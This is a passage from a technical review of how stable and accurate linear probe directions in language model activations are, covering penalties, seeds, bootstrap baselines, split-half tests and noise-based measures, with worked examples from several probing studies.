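The mean difference is much more stable than the discriminant by the ordinary cosine, but less stable by the Mahalanobis cosine, which compares the scores. It is also less accurate. The moderate penalty does best on every measure because it suppresses errors in the low-variance coordinates without giving the high-variance ones full weight. In practice the covariance must also be estimated, and an estimate from 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions has no inverse, so the unpenalised discriminant cannot be computed.

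In this example the penalty does no harm, because the discriminant and the mean difference have the same target. In the two-coordinate example their targets differ, and the fitted direction is (1 + λ, −1). Raising λ from 1 to 9 reduces the angle between this direction and the mean difference from 27 to 6 degrees, but lowers accuracy from 0.98 to 0.87. The penalty biases the probe, so even with unlimited data it would not converge to (1, −1) unless the penalty shrank as the dataset grew. The penalty also moves the activation pattern away from the mean difference. With λ = 1, the pattern points along (3, 1), which is 18 degrees from the mean difference.

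The limiting direction also depends on scaling. Many researchers standardise the activations before fitting the probe, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, then convert the weights back to the original scale. As λ grows, the converted direction approaches the mean difference with each coordinate divided by its variance, which can be far from the plain mean difference.

### Why stability cannot choose the estimator

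An estimator can be perfectly stable and still be useless. One that always returned the first coordinate axis would give the same direction for any data. A more realistic example is the average of all training activations, which ignores the labels. Suppose that every activation in the original running example also contained the same offset of length 50, perpendicular to the true direction. The average of 64 activations would then have a squared signal of 2,500 and a sampling error of 2,048/64 = 32. Averages from two independent samples would have a cosine of 0.99, compared with 0.33 for the mean difference, but would classify at chance. The cosine would stay at 0.99 after shuffling the labels, which shows that this stability doesn't depend on them.

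A shared offset can also hide an important difference between two average activations, so a high cosine between them would not show that they are interchangeable. Mehrafarin and Konstas note that the average of a question's recovering activations lies close to the average of its failed ones. When they rotated the last activation of the answer-only prompt in LLaMA to point along the recovering average, the model's mean accuracy across the 25 tasks was 80 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the failed average.

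Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) evaluate probes on both stability and accuracy in *RAPTOR*. Their probe, also called RAPTOR, is a ridge-penalised logistic probe. They standardise the activations, choose the penalty strength λ that gives the highest validation accuracy, refit on the training and validation examples together, and convert the weights back to the original coordinates. They mainly compare it with the same kind of probe at a fixed penalty, the mean difference, and GCS, which represents a concept as a distribution of directions.

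Gao and colleagues tested stability on three language models and six datasets, for 18 settings and 768 layers in total. At each layer, they refitted every method 20 times, each time dropping a random 20 per cent of the training and validation examples. They averaged the absolute cosine over all pairs of refits, then over layers. The median across settings was 0.90 for RAPTOR and 0.81 for the fixed penalty, and RAPTOR was more stable in 15 of the 18.

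The mean difference and GCS were even more stable, which Gao and colleagues attribute to averaging. At each setting's most stable layer, the median rounded to 1.00 for both of them and for RAPTOR. But both were less accurate than RAPTOR. In the full comparison of six models and six datasets, the mean difference trailed RAPTOR by 7.15 percentage points on average over layers and by 3.96 points at the layer chosen on validation data. GCS trailed by 1.75 points at the chosen layer.

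Overlap between refits raises their agreement here too. Two refits that each keep 80 per cent of the examples share, on average, 80 per cent of their data, so a mean difference fitted to pure noise would score about 0.8. If the same baseline applied to logistic probes, a score of 0.81 would correspond to an agreement of 0.05 between independent training sets, and 0.90 to 0.5. The baseline for a penalised logistic probe may well be lower, and finding it would require refitting with shuffled labels. Baselines for bootstrap refits also differ between estimators.

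Gao and colleagues support the use of ridge with a mathematical model in which activations are normal with equal variance in every direction, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The fitted weight vector then has a component of length α along the true direction and one of length σ at right angles to it. As with S and T for the mean difference, two independent fits have a cosine of about α²/(α² + σ²). In this model, the penalty affects accuracy only through α/σ, and accuracy rises with that ratio. The cosine does too, so the most accurate penalty is also the most stable. The trade-off between accuracy and stability in the real data must come from something the model leaves out, and unequal variances are an obvious candidate. Gao and colleagues tested the model on real activations for accuracy but not for stability. Across 12 settings, predicted and measured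 accuracy had a median correlation of 0.90 as the sample size varied, with the best penalty chosen for each.

On easy concepts, probes trained with many different values of λ may all classify the whole validation set correctly. Choosing λ by validation accuracy is then arbitrary, although the probes' directions may be quite different. Validation log-loss distinguishes them better because it also depends on the size of the scores. Another option is to take the largest λ whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best.

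### Random seeds and starting weights

With a ridge penalty and examples from both classes, the logistic loss is strictly convex and has exactly one minimum. Any solver that runs to convergence will find it, so the random seed affects the result only through rounding and the stopping tolerance. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained their probes until no coordinate of the gradient exceeded one millionth. The differences between their probes across folds therefore come almost entirely from the data, including any change in the penalty that cross-validation selected.

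Without a penalty, the starting weights can survive training. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to w is

−Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ / (1 + exp(yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))),

a weighted sum of the training activations. Plain gradient descent can therefore move w only within their span. With 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions, the span has at most 64 dimensions, and the part of the starting vector in the other 1,984 or more never changes.

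The frozen part need not be small. PyTorch, a widely used software library, by default draws each starting weight uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, which gives a starting vector of length about 0.58, of which 0.57 lies outside the span. In the running example, suppose training adds a component of length 0.72 along the mean difference. The training examples then have scores of around +5 and −5, and the average loss is below 0.01. Two runs on the same data with different seeds would have a cosine of only

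0.72² / (0.72² + 0.57²) ≈ 0.62.

Accuracy on new examples would be about 0.965 instead of 0.99, a difference too small to detect with a small test set. Longer training barely helps, because raising the agreement between seeds to 0.95 would require scores of about ±17, and by then the gradient is less than a ten-millionth of its initial size. Initializing the weights at zero removes the problem, and so does a ridge penalty, which shrinks the frozen part at every step.

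Adam, the optimiser that Reblitz-Richardson used for the moral probes, rescales the step in each coordinate separately, so its updates can leave the span. This removes the frozen part but distorts the direction in a different way. Adam's first step changes every weight by the same amount, and only the sign of each weight's gradient determines the direction of the change. If the gradient lies along a mean difference with normally distributed coordinates, the vector of signs has a cosine of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 with that difference. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the cosine of 0.67 to 0.72 between weight vector and mean difference as a sign that the weights capture more of what is specific to each moral concern, but the optimiser could account for part of the angle.

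Seed effects can be large relative to the quantity being measured, as the false clusters at 0.38 and 0.28 in the unseeded moral run show. The higher values appeared as spikes at checkpoints that were multiples of 5,000 training steps, so they could have been mistaken for a periodic change in the model. In the seeded run, the average cosine between the six directions rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 at step 5,000, then declined to 0.29 by step 36,000. The gap between the false clusters was twice as large as this decline.

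Fixing the seed can also introduce an error when a researcher compares several concepts. If every probe starts from the same weights, all the directions share whatever remains of those weights after training. With the lengths in the example above, probes for two unrelated concepts would have a cosine of about 0.4. The effect was probably small in the moral study, because six probes trained by the same procedure on non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, had an average cosine of only 0.013.

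Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, measured how closely probe directions agree across seeds in a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, one more often than the other. Each state holds 512 numbers for each cell of a 30-by-30 maze. Using five seeds, they trained linear probes on these numbers to detect properties of single cells. The table gives accuracy and the average cosine between directions from different seeds at the final step. Random directions would average 0.035.

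| Property of the cell | Slower state: accuracy | Slower state: cosine | Faster state: accuracy | Faster state: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 100.0% | 0.79 | 100.0% | 0.84 |
| On the shortest path | 98.6% | 0.77 | 98.9% | 0.84 |
| Corner on a path | 81.0% | 0.19 | 88.2% | 0.81 |
| Junction | 77.8% | 0.07 | 86.1% | 0.70 |
| Near the goal | 84.9% | 0.06 | 89.8% | 0.34 |
| Near the start | 83.0% | 0.06 | 89.2% | 0.29 |
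| Dead end | 83.5% | 0.02 | 89.5% | 0.22 |

In the slower state, the dead-end probes were right 83.5 per cent of the time, but their directions agreed with each other no more than random directions do. The more accurate probe was not always the more stable one. In the faster state, the junction probe was less accurate than the dead-end probe but far more stable.

The seed determined both the starting weights and which mazes were in the training set, so these cosines do not isolate the effect of the starting weights. Some of the accuracy may also reflect how rare a property is. In the main set of probes, the probe for whether a cell is near the start was 97.9 per cent accurate. A probe that always predicted "no" would match that if about 19 of the 900 cells were near the start. If the classes were also unbalanced in the seed comparison, the least stable probes may have learned little more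 than the base rate.

The same study's Sudoku probes show how a shared seed can inflate the similarity between concepts. One probe detects whether a digit breaks the rules for its row, another for its column and a third for its box. The average cosine between the three directions was 0.95 under the same seed, but directions for a single property had a cosine of only 0.71 across seeds. If all the errors were independent, even three probes for the same property would average at most about 0.71. The excess must come from errors that the probes share through their training examples or starting weights. Comparing the row direction from one seed with the column direction from another would remove most of this excess.

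## Bootstrap resampling and what its cosines mean

With only 32 examples per class, a researcher may be reluctant to set half aside for a second estimate. The bootstrap avoids this by treating the collected examples as the whole population. The researcher draws new samples from them, refits the probe on each and records how far the direction moves. The results are easy to misread because the refitted directions resemble the original even when the labels are random.

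### The procedure

1. Choose the unit to resample. This should be the largest group of texts with a common source, such as a matched pair, a template, a speaker or a source document.

2. From n units, draw n with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep twins together. If the classes are unpaired, draw from each class separately.

3. Refit everything that depended on the data the first time, including the scaling of the coordinates, the penalty strength and the choice of layer. If the tuning uses cross-validation, put all copies of a unit in the same fold. Otherwise the same example can appear in both the training and the validation data, which favours probes that memorise.

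4. Convert the weights back to the original activation coordinates and take the cosine with the direction fitted on all the data. Keep its sign.

5. Repeat at least 200 times and average. The result is the bootstrap cosine b.

6. Shuffle the labels and run the whole procedure again, including the fit on all the data.

The bootstrap cosine can depend heavily on which unit is resampled. Suppose the 32 texts in each class of the running example came from eight templates, four from each, and texts from one template shared half of their variance. The sampling error T would rise from 128 to 320, and the mean difference's cosine with the true direction would fall from 0.58 to 0.41. Resampling whole templates would give a bootstrap cosine of 0.76. Resampling single texts would give 0.87, because it breaks up the templates and misses most of the error they cause. Without any templates the bootstrap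 cosine would be 0.77, so resampling single texts would make the direction look more stable with templates than without them, even though it is less accurate.

Researchers also use a different bootstrap procedure to compute confidence intervals. For the accuracy of a trained probe, they resample the test examples and leave the probe unchanged. For a derived quantity, such as the average cosine among six concept directions, they resample the training units, refit all six probes and recompute the average each time.

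### Why random labels give a high cosine

For the mean difference, write a refitted direction as θ* = θ + e*, where e* is the error that resampling adds. This error averages zero over resamples, so the dot product θ*·θ averages ‖θ‖², which is about S + T. Resampling repeats the original sampling step with the collected examples as the population, so the squared length of e* is about T again. The refit's squared length is therefore about S + 2T, and

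b ≈ (S + T) / √((S + T)(S + 2T)) = √((S + T) / (S + 2T)).

The derivation assumes independent units and noise spread over many dimensions. It also assumes more than a handful of units, since the squared length of e* is more exactly (1 − 1/n)T.

With no signal, S = 0 and b is √(1/2) ≈ 0.71 in any number of dimensions. This baseline depends little on the number of units unless there are very few, and with five speakers it rises to 0.75. If one compares refits with each other instead of with the original direction, the expected cosine is b² and the baseline is 0.5.

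In the running example, b is 0.77, but the fitted direction has a cosine of only 0.58 with the true one. About 95 per cent of refits would have cosines between 0.72 and 0.83 with the fitted direction, but this range is not a confidence interval for the fitted direction's cosine with the true one. Drawing more resamples would make the average cosine more precise but would not move it towards 0.58.

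One can, however, calculate the agreement with the truth from b. Let c be the fitted direction's cosine with the true direction, so that c² = S/(S + T). Then 1/b² = 1 + T/(S + T) = 2 − c², which gives

c ≈ √(2 − 1/b²).

A bootstrap cosine of 0.80 thus implies a cosine with the truth of 0.66, and one of 0.95 implies 0.94.

The baseline is different for a maximum-margin probe, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Unpenalised logistic regression on separable data approaches this probe if training continues long enough. When there are very many dimensions, the centred training activations are nearly perpendicular to each other and about equally long. Every example then lies on the margin and contributes about equally to the weight vector, which is roughly proportional to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

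A second copy of an example adds no new constraint, so only distinct examples matter. A given unit is missing from a resample with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e ≈ 0.368. The refit is therefore a sum over about 63.2 per cent of the terms in the original, and with random labels its cosine with the original is

√0.632 ≈ 0.80.

When there is a signal, T/0.632 replaces 2T in the denominator of the formula for b. In the running example, b is then 0.85, while the direction's cosine with the truth is still about 0.58.

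Both cases follow the same pattern. If resampling adds k times the original error, then 1/b² = 1 + k(1 − c²). The constant k is 1 for the mean difference and about 0.58 for the maximum-margin probe. It also determines the no-signal baseline b₀, through 1/b₀² = 1 + k. Eliminating k gives

c² ≈ 1 − (1/b² − 1) / (1/b₀² − 1).

A shuffled-label run measures b₀, so a researcher can use this formula without deriving k for the probe. This approach assumes k is about the same for real and shuffled labels, which may not hold when the signal is strong.

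| Bootstrap cosine | Implied cosine with the truth, mean difference | Implied cosine with the truth, maximum margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.47 | Below the baseline |
| 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Cosines near 1 mean much the same for both estimators. Between 0.75 and 0.90, where many published values lie, the interpretation depends heavily on the baseline.

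### Bootstrapping regression in high dimensions

Statisticians have studied the related problem of how well the bootstrap works for a single regression coefficient when the number of predictors p is a sizeable fraction of the number of observations n. *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (El Karoui and Purdom, 2016) examines two common methods. The pairs bootstrap redraws whole observations, as in the procedure above. The residual bootstrap keeps the predictors fixed and creates new outcomes by adding randomly redrawn residuals to the fitted values.

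They found that as p/n grows, the pairs bootstrap gives intervals so wide that they are nearly useless, while the residual bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. In their least-squares simulations, the residual bootstrap's nominal 95 per cent intervals missed the true coefficient 10 to 15 per cent of the time at p/n = 0.3 and about 20 per cent of the time at 0.5. *Finite Sample Valid Inference via Calibrated Bootstrap* (2024) reports the same contrast at p/n = 0.3 for every sample size tested.

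The residual bootstrap fails because a flexible model fits part of the noise, which shrinks the residuals' variance by a factor of about 1 − p/n, where p is the number of weights and n the number of examples. Few-shot probes are the extreme case, because a least-squares probe with more weights than examples can fit every label exactly. The residuals are then all zero, so each refit would return the same direction and the bootstrap cosine would be exactly 1.

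Zhao and Candès (2022), in *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, explain why the pairs bootstrap fails for logistic regression. Only about 63 per cent of the observations in a resample are distinct, so the ratio of predictors to distinct observations rises by a factor of 1.58. Bias and variance both grow with this ratio. In one simulation with 4,000 observations and 400 predictors, a coefficient had a true value of 4.78. Estimates from repeated experiments averaged 5.56, with a standard deviation of 1.34. Pairs-bootstrap estimates from a single dataset averaged 8.63, with a standard deviation of 1.71.

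A resample can also be separable when the original dataset is not, and the maximum-likelihood estimate then does not exist. For random labels in 2,048 dimensions, Cover's limit is about 4,096 distinct examples. A resample repeats some examples and omits others, so the original dataset would have to contain roughly 6,500 for a resample to reach that limit.

Zhao and Candès propose shrinking the fitted coefficients towards zero, drawing new labels from the shrunken model and refitting. In the same simulation, this gave an average of 5.54 and a standard deviation of 1.39, both close to the true values. But the method starts from a maximum-likelihood estimate, so it can't be used with 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions. El Karoui and Purdom's alternative to the pairs bootstrap relies on knowing a lot about how the data arose.

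The known guarantees also offer little help for probes. According to *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2026), earlier proofs for the pairs bootstrap require p to grow slightly more slowly than n, and those for the residual bootstrap require p² to grow more slowly than n. With p = d = 2,048, p² is about 4.2 million.

These results are consistent with the high baselines above. When the pairs bootstrap exaggerates the spread of the coefficients, k is greater than 1, and the formula for the mean difference would understate a probe's agreement with the truth. The same formula would overstate that agreement for a maximum-margin probe in very many dimensions. Therefore, no single threshold for the bootstrap cosine can suit every probe.

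### The moral-foundations study

Reblitz-Richardson bootstrapped the six moral probes at every layer of OLMo-2 1B. He counted a direction as stable if the cosine between the resampled and full-data directions, averaged over 200 resamples, exceeded 0.8. The table summarises the results at every third layer.

| Layer | Lowest of the six | Average | Highest of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
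| 3 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 15 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

None of the six directions passes the threshold at layers 0 to 2. From layer 6 onwards, all of them pass except authority at layer 8, which reaches 0.792. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that directions become better determined as the model's representations become more specialised with depth, and he limits his main claims to layers 6 to 15.

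The labels clearly carry some signal, since the probes classify at least 14 of 16 test examples correctly at every layer. But this accuracy doesn't show how well the training examples determine the probe directions. The mean-difference formula implies that the average cosine with the true direction would rise from 0.54 at layer 0 to 0.74 at layer 15. For a maximum-margin probe trained on 32 pairs, the no-signal baseline is 0.80, so passing the threshold would show almost nothing. However, the derivation of this baseline can't describe these probes, because most of their bootstrap cosines at the early layers are lower than it allows even for random labels.

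The real baseline could be well below 0.71, because Adam's first step depends only on the signs of the mean difference's coordinates. If those coordinates are normally distributed and the labels are random, the cosine between the sign vectors of the original and a refit is (2/π) arcsin(0.71) ≈ 0.50. With that baseline, a bootstrap cosine of 0.8 would imply a cosine of roughly 0.9 between the probe's direction and the one it would learn from unlimited data. The actual probes train for 50 passes, so their baseline may lie anywhere between 0.50 and 0.71.

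A shuffled-label run through the same code would settle the matter, but Reblitz-Richardson does not report one in the main text or the appendices. Probing, geometry and bootstrap together took about five minutes on a laptop, so 20 shuffles would take less than two hours. They would also test his claim about depth. The scale of the activations changes between layers, so with a fixed learning rate and number of passes, probes at different layers may end at different stages of training. If the shuffled-label baseline also rose with depth, part of the trend would come from these training settings.

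The random seed was also not fixed across runs, according to the appendix. If each refit started from new weights, some of the movement that the bootstrap recorded came from the seed. Another analysis in the same study may be evidence of this. If resampling disturbs two concepts' directions independently, it should multiply the cosine between them by the product of their bootstrap cosines. At layer 7, this would reduce the average cosine among the six directions from 0.26 to about 0.18, but the reported average over resamples is 0.24. Either resampling moved the directions less in that analysis than in the stability test, or it moved them in a correlated way. If the seed explains the difference, the training examples determine the directions better than the stability values suggest.

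Reblitz-Richardson had only 16 training pairs per probe for his 15 moral dilemmas, each of which sets two foundations against each other. He used 50 resamples and lowered the threshold to 0.7 because of the smaller sample, and 239 of 240 directions passed. But the baseline does not fall with the sample size. It is 0.72 for a mean difference from 16 pairs, so even random labels would usually pass.

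In OLMo-2 7B, 110 of 192 directions exceeded 0.8, compared with 70 of 96 in the 1B model. The rest were between 0.72 and 0.80. Sanctity exceeded 0.8 at 29 of 32 layers and fairness at only 7, but so many values are close to 0.8 that small differences can change these counts considerably.

### Samples that share no examples

Split-half tests avoid most of these problems. With no signal, the expected cosine between the probe directions fitted on the two halves is zero for any of these estimators, as long as the fits don't share starting weights. Cosines from different splits aren't independent, so their spread is not a standard error for their average.

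If the halves agree at ρ, squaring the earlier formula for agreement with the truth gives the agreement to expect between two independent samples of the full size:

2ρ / (1 + ρ),

which in the running example turns 0.2 into the correct value of 0.33. The bootstrap leads to the same answer for the mean difference, since b² = 0.6 and 2 − 1/0.6 = 0.33. In real data, a large discrepancy between the two would suggest that the units are not independent or that the assumed baseline is wrong.

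With plenty of data, one can train probes on separate full-sized samples and compare them directly. The ten probes in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, each trained on its own 500 examples, had pairwise cosines from about 0.17 to 0.33. If their errors are independent, the average of 0.25 implies that each probe has a cosine of about 0.5 with their common target. Under the formulas above, such a probe would have a bootstrap cosine of 0.76 or 0.83, depending on the estimator, and 0.83 would count as stable in the moral study.

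Averaging the ten directions would raise the cosine with the target from 0.5 to about 0.88. Averaging bootstrap refits would not, because they all come from the same 500 examples. For the mean difference, the average of the refits approaches the original direction.

Reblitz-Richardson also compared his moral directions with directions from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of short scenarios that psychologists wrote and validated independently. For each foundation, he used the five scenarios that survey respondents had classified most consistently. At layer 12 of OLMo-2 7B, the cosines between matching mean-difference directions ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty.

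These values are low, but sampling error alone could explain that. In the running example, directions from 5 and from 32 examples per class have cosines of 0.27 and 0.58 with the true direction, so their cosine with each other would be only about 0.16 even if both sets measured the same concept. Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive cosines as evidence that the directions reflect the model and not just one dataset. However, he reports cosines only for matching foundations. If all moral directions share a component, the care direction from one dataset might be just as similar to the fairness direction from the other.

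*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* makes this kind of comparison for emotion directions from separate halves of ten speakers. Anger was nearly as similar to surprise (0.60) as to itself (0.65), and happiness was also nearly as similar to surprise (0.59) as to itself (0.60). Sadness was clearly distinct, with a similarity to itself 0.58 higher than to any other emotion.

The split-half formula for agreement with the truth gives a cosine of about 0.89 between an anger direction from all ten speakers and the direction for speakers in general. Resampling single clips would miss most of the remaining error, because it would keep the same ten voices. Averaging over all 126 ways to divide the ten speakers into two groups of five would better show whether differences as small as 0.01 and 0.05 are real.

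### Correcting the angle between two concepts

In the earlier example of care and loyalty, sampling error reduced a true cosine of 0.6 to a measured 0.2. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the true mean differences for two concepts. If the errors in their estimates are independent, the expected dot product is still δ₁·δ₂, but the errors lengthen both vectors. The measured cosine is therefore the true cosine times c₁c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the cosines of the estimates with δ₁ and δ₂ respectively. Dividing the measured cosine by c₁c₂ corrects for the sampling error.

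The agreement between two independent estimates of the same concept is a₁ = c₁² for one concept and a₂ = c₂² for the other. This gives the correction for attenuation:

true cosine ≈ measured cosine / √(a₁a₂).

For care and loyalty, dividing 0.2 by 0.33 recovers 0.6. The correction also magnifies random error, so a corrected value can exceed 1. The measured cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.02, which becomes about 0.06 after division, before allowing for error in a₁ and a₂.

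In the speech study, the reported margins imply that the surprise direction's agreement with itself is between about 0.61 and 0.65. The corrected cosine between anger and surprise is then 0.92 to 0.95, so most of the measured angle between them comes from differences between speakers. The model still distinguishes the two emotions, since a probe at the same layer separated them with an accuracy of 0.875 on unfamiliar speakers.

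The correction matters for the moral study's central claim, that the six foundations have separate but related directions. Reblitz-Richardson bases this claim on an average cosine of about 0.26; a value above 0.95 would have meant that the foundations had collapsed into one direction. But the ten toxicity probes had an average cosine of 0.25, even though all ten were trained to detect the same concept. Whether 0.26 indicates different concepts depends on how closely two independent estimates of the same foundation would agree.

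The bootstrap values do not determine the corrected cosine without a baseline. At layer 7, where they average 0.82, the mean-difference baseline would give a corrected cosine of about 0.5. A baseline of 0.50 would give 0.31, and one of 0.80 would give 1.7, which is impossible for a cosine. Fitting each foundation's direction separately on two halves of 16 pairs would be better. If the care direction from one half were no closer to the care direction from the other half than to the fairness direction, the data would give no evidence that care and fairness have separate directions.

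The correction also fails if the errors are correlated. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular true directions, but the researcher contrasts both with the same 32 neutral texts. The error in the neutral average then enters both estimated directions. In the running example, this shared error alone would produce a cosine of 0.33, and the correction would raise it to 1.0, wrongly implying that the two concepts have the same direction.

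When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with the same 40 neutral statements, the average cosine between their probes was 0.53, compared with 0.013 for the non-moral probes that had their own matched neutral texts. He attributes the increase to a general difference between marked and neutral text. Some of it may instead be sampling error from the shared statements. Giving each concept a separate set of neutral texts from the same source could test this.

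Attenuation also affects confidence intervals for such cosines. The bootstrap interval for the average cosine among the moral directions at layer 7 is 0.22 to 0.25, which excludes the original estimate of 0.26. Each refit adds noise to directions that are already noisy, which pushes the whole interval down. A common remedy is to reflect the interval around the estimate, which would give about 0.27 to 0.30.

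Reflection does not remove all of the bias when noise dominates. In the running example, a true cosine of 0.6 gives a measured value of 0.2 and a bootstrap average of 0.12. Adding the 0.08 difference back to the measured value gives 0.28, which is less than half the true value. The intervals do support the moral study's narrower conclusion that its moral directions are more similar to one another than the matched non-moral ones are. The resampled difference was 0.223, with an interval from 0.202 to 0.244, and attenuation makes a real difference look smaller.

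### Bootstrapping the best of many seeds

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each probe design with 100 random seeds, kept the seed with the lowest validation loss and reported its test loss. This reduced test loss by 0.008 on average compared with taking the median seed. To compute an error bar, they wanted to know how much the result would vary if they trained another 100 seeds and again kept the best.

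The obvious method is to resample the 100 trained probes with replacement and select the best of each resample. The resulting interval depends almost entirely on the test losses of four probes. The best of the original 100 appears in 63 per cent of resamples and is selected whenever it appears. The second-best is selected in another 23 per cent, the third-best in 9 per cent and the fourth-best in 3 per cent. Kramár and colleagues call such intervals degenerate. They can be far too narrow if those four losses happen to be similar.

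Their solution is to smooth the data first. They estimate a continuous joint distribution of validation and test loss from the 100 probes, then draw 100 artificial pairs of losses from it and record the test loss of the pair with the lowest validation loss. They repeat this 20,000 times and use the middle 95 per cent of the recorded test losses as the interval. Smoothing allows the selected pair to be slightly better than any actual probe, but the interval then depends partly on the amount of smoothing. The interval covers only variation between seeds, since the training and test examples stay the same.

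The ordinary bootstrap would make directions look more stable than they are. Even if probes with different seeds had perpendicular directions, the original best probe would win again in 63 per cent of resamples, so the average cosine with the original would be 0.63. Smoothing is not practical for vectors with thousands of coordinates. A researcher could instead divide the 100 seeds into ten groups of ten, select the best probe in each group and compare the ten winners. Each probe belongs to only one group, so no probe is compared with itself. This measures the stability of a best-of-ten procedure, which may differ somewhat from that of best-of-100.

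## Adding noise to activations and inputs

Noise tests keep the same texts but perturb the values the model computes from them, whereas retraining on fewer or resampled examples changes which texts determine a direction. Researchers use four noise tests, which differ in where the noise is added and whether the probe is refit.

| Source of noise | Is the probe refitted? | What the result measures |
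|---|---|---|
| Random noise on test activations | No | How far test examples lie from the decision boundary |
| Random noise on training activations | Yes | How far the direction moves |
| Errors in the input text | Usually not | Whether the probe still ranks or classifies examples correctly |
| Rounding in the hardware | No | Whether the same text still gets the same verdict |

Since only refitting can move the direction, a frozen probe can pass the other three tests even if its direction is mostly sampling error.

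### Accuracy of a frozen probe

Scale the weight vector w to length one and divide the bias b by the same factor, which leaves every classification unchanged. The margin of test example i is then

mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b),

its signed distance from the decision boundary, which is positive if the probe classifies the example correctly. Now add independent normal noise with standard deviation τ to every coordinate. Because w has length one, the score changes by a normal amount that also has standard deviation τ, so the example ends up on the correct side with probability Φ(mᵢ/τ). Over M test examples,

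accuracy(τ) = (1/M) Σᵢ Φ(mᵢ/τ).

The formula does not include the number of dimensions. At τ = 1, a noise vector in 2,048 dimensions is about 45 units long, but its component along w is typically about 1 unit.

Critical noise is the smallest τ at which accuracy falls below a set threshold, usually 0.6. If all examples have the same margin m, accuracy reaches 0.6 when m/τ = 0.253, so critical noise is 3.95m. When margins vary, most are still small compared with τ at this noise level, so Φ(mᵢ/τ) is close to ½ + mᵢ/(τ√(2π)), and critical noise is about four times the average margin. If the classes are the same size, this is twice the distance between their average scores.

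Scatter within the classes affects critical noise much less than it affects accuracy without noise. If margins are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the probe is right only 69 per cent of the time without noise, but its critical noise is 3.4, compared with 3.95 for a perfect probe whose margins are all 1.

In the running example, a probe with cosine c to the true direction has normally distributed margins with mean 4c and variance 1. Its accuracy under noise is Φ(4c/√(1 + τ²)), which gives the values below for the mean difference. The last column shows them rounded up to the next level of a grid that studies have used: 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100.

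| Examples per class | Average margin | Critical noise | Critical noise on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 32 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 128 | 3.3 | 12.9 | 30 |
| 320 | 3.7 | 14.4 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 15.8 | 30 |

The representation is the same in every row. Critical noise rises from 9 to 14 between 32 and 320 examples only because the probe is better aligned with the true direction, and on the grid this increase appears threefold. Critical noise values are therefore comparable only when the probes were trained with the same estimator on the same amount of data.

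### Critical noise during pre-training

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* used critical noise to follow a model's development after accuracy had stopped changing. The study trained probes to separate moral from neutral sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", at each of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B at 37 checkpoints. It ran the frozen-probe test at the seven grid levels and averaged accuracy over ten noise draws. It assigned a critical noise of 100 to any layer whose accuracy stayed above 0.6 at every noise level. The table gives averages over layers.

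| Training step | Accuracy | Critical noise, all layers | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.586 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.731 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.942 | 18.3 | 8.6 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.946 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.948 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 22.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.953 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

Accuracy hardly changed after step 4,000, while critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7. Late layers tolerated much more noise than early ones. Part of the initial rise in critical noise comes from the scoring rule, which assigns the lowest value on the grid to any layer whose accuracy is below 0.6 without noise.

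Critical noise also depends on the scale of the activations. If a layer multiplied all its activations by eight, every margin and the critical noise would grow eightfold, but the classes would be no easier to separate. In OLMo-2 1B, the root-mean-square (RMS) size of a coordinate grows from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones, so the same noise is much larger relative to the activations in the early layers.

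To correct for changes in activation scale, the study divided each layer's activations by their RMS at each checkpoint, retrained the probes and repeated the noise test. Average critical noise was then nearly flat, at 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. The ratio between late and early layers stayed between 1.8 and 3.1, whereas before the correction it had been 7.1 at step 36,000 and as high as 14.7 at step 10,000. Changes in scale therefore accounted for most of what critical noise had seemed to show beyond accuracy.

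The study also ran the test on pairs in which the context determines the moral judgement, such as lying to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him. Between steps 7,000 and 30,000, critical noise fell from 4.65 to 2.46 on average over four random splits of the data, which met a criterion set in advance for a real decline. After normalisation, it rose from 4.1 to 5.9. Repeating the test on four splits had not exposed the effect of scale, because all four used activations from the same checkpoints and so had the same change in scale.

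*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* recommends using normalised values to compare layers and raw values to compare results within a layer, including between checkpoints. Its results are evidence against the second recommendation, because the decline during training also disappeared after normalisation, which suggests that activations at the same layer shrank from one checkpoint to the next.

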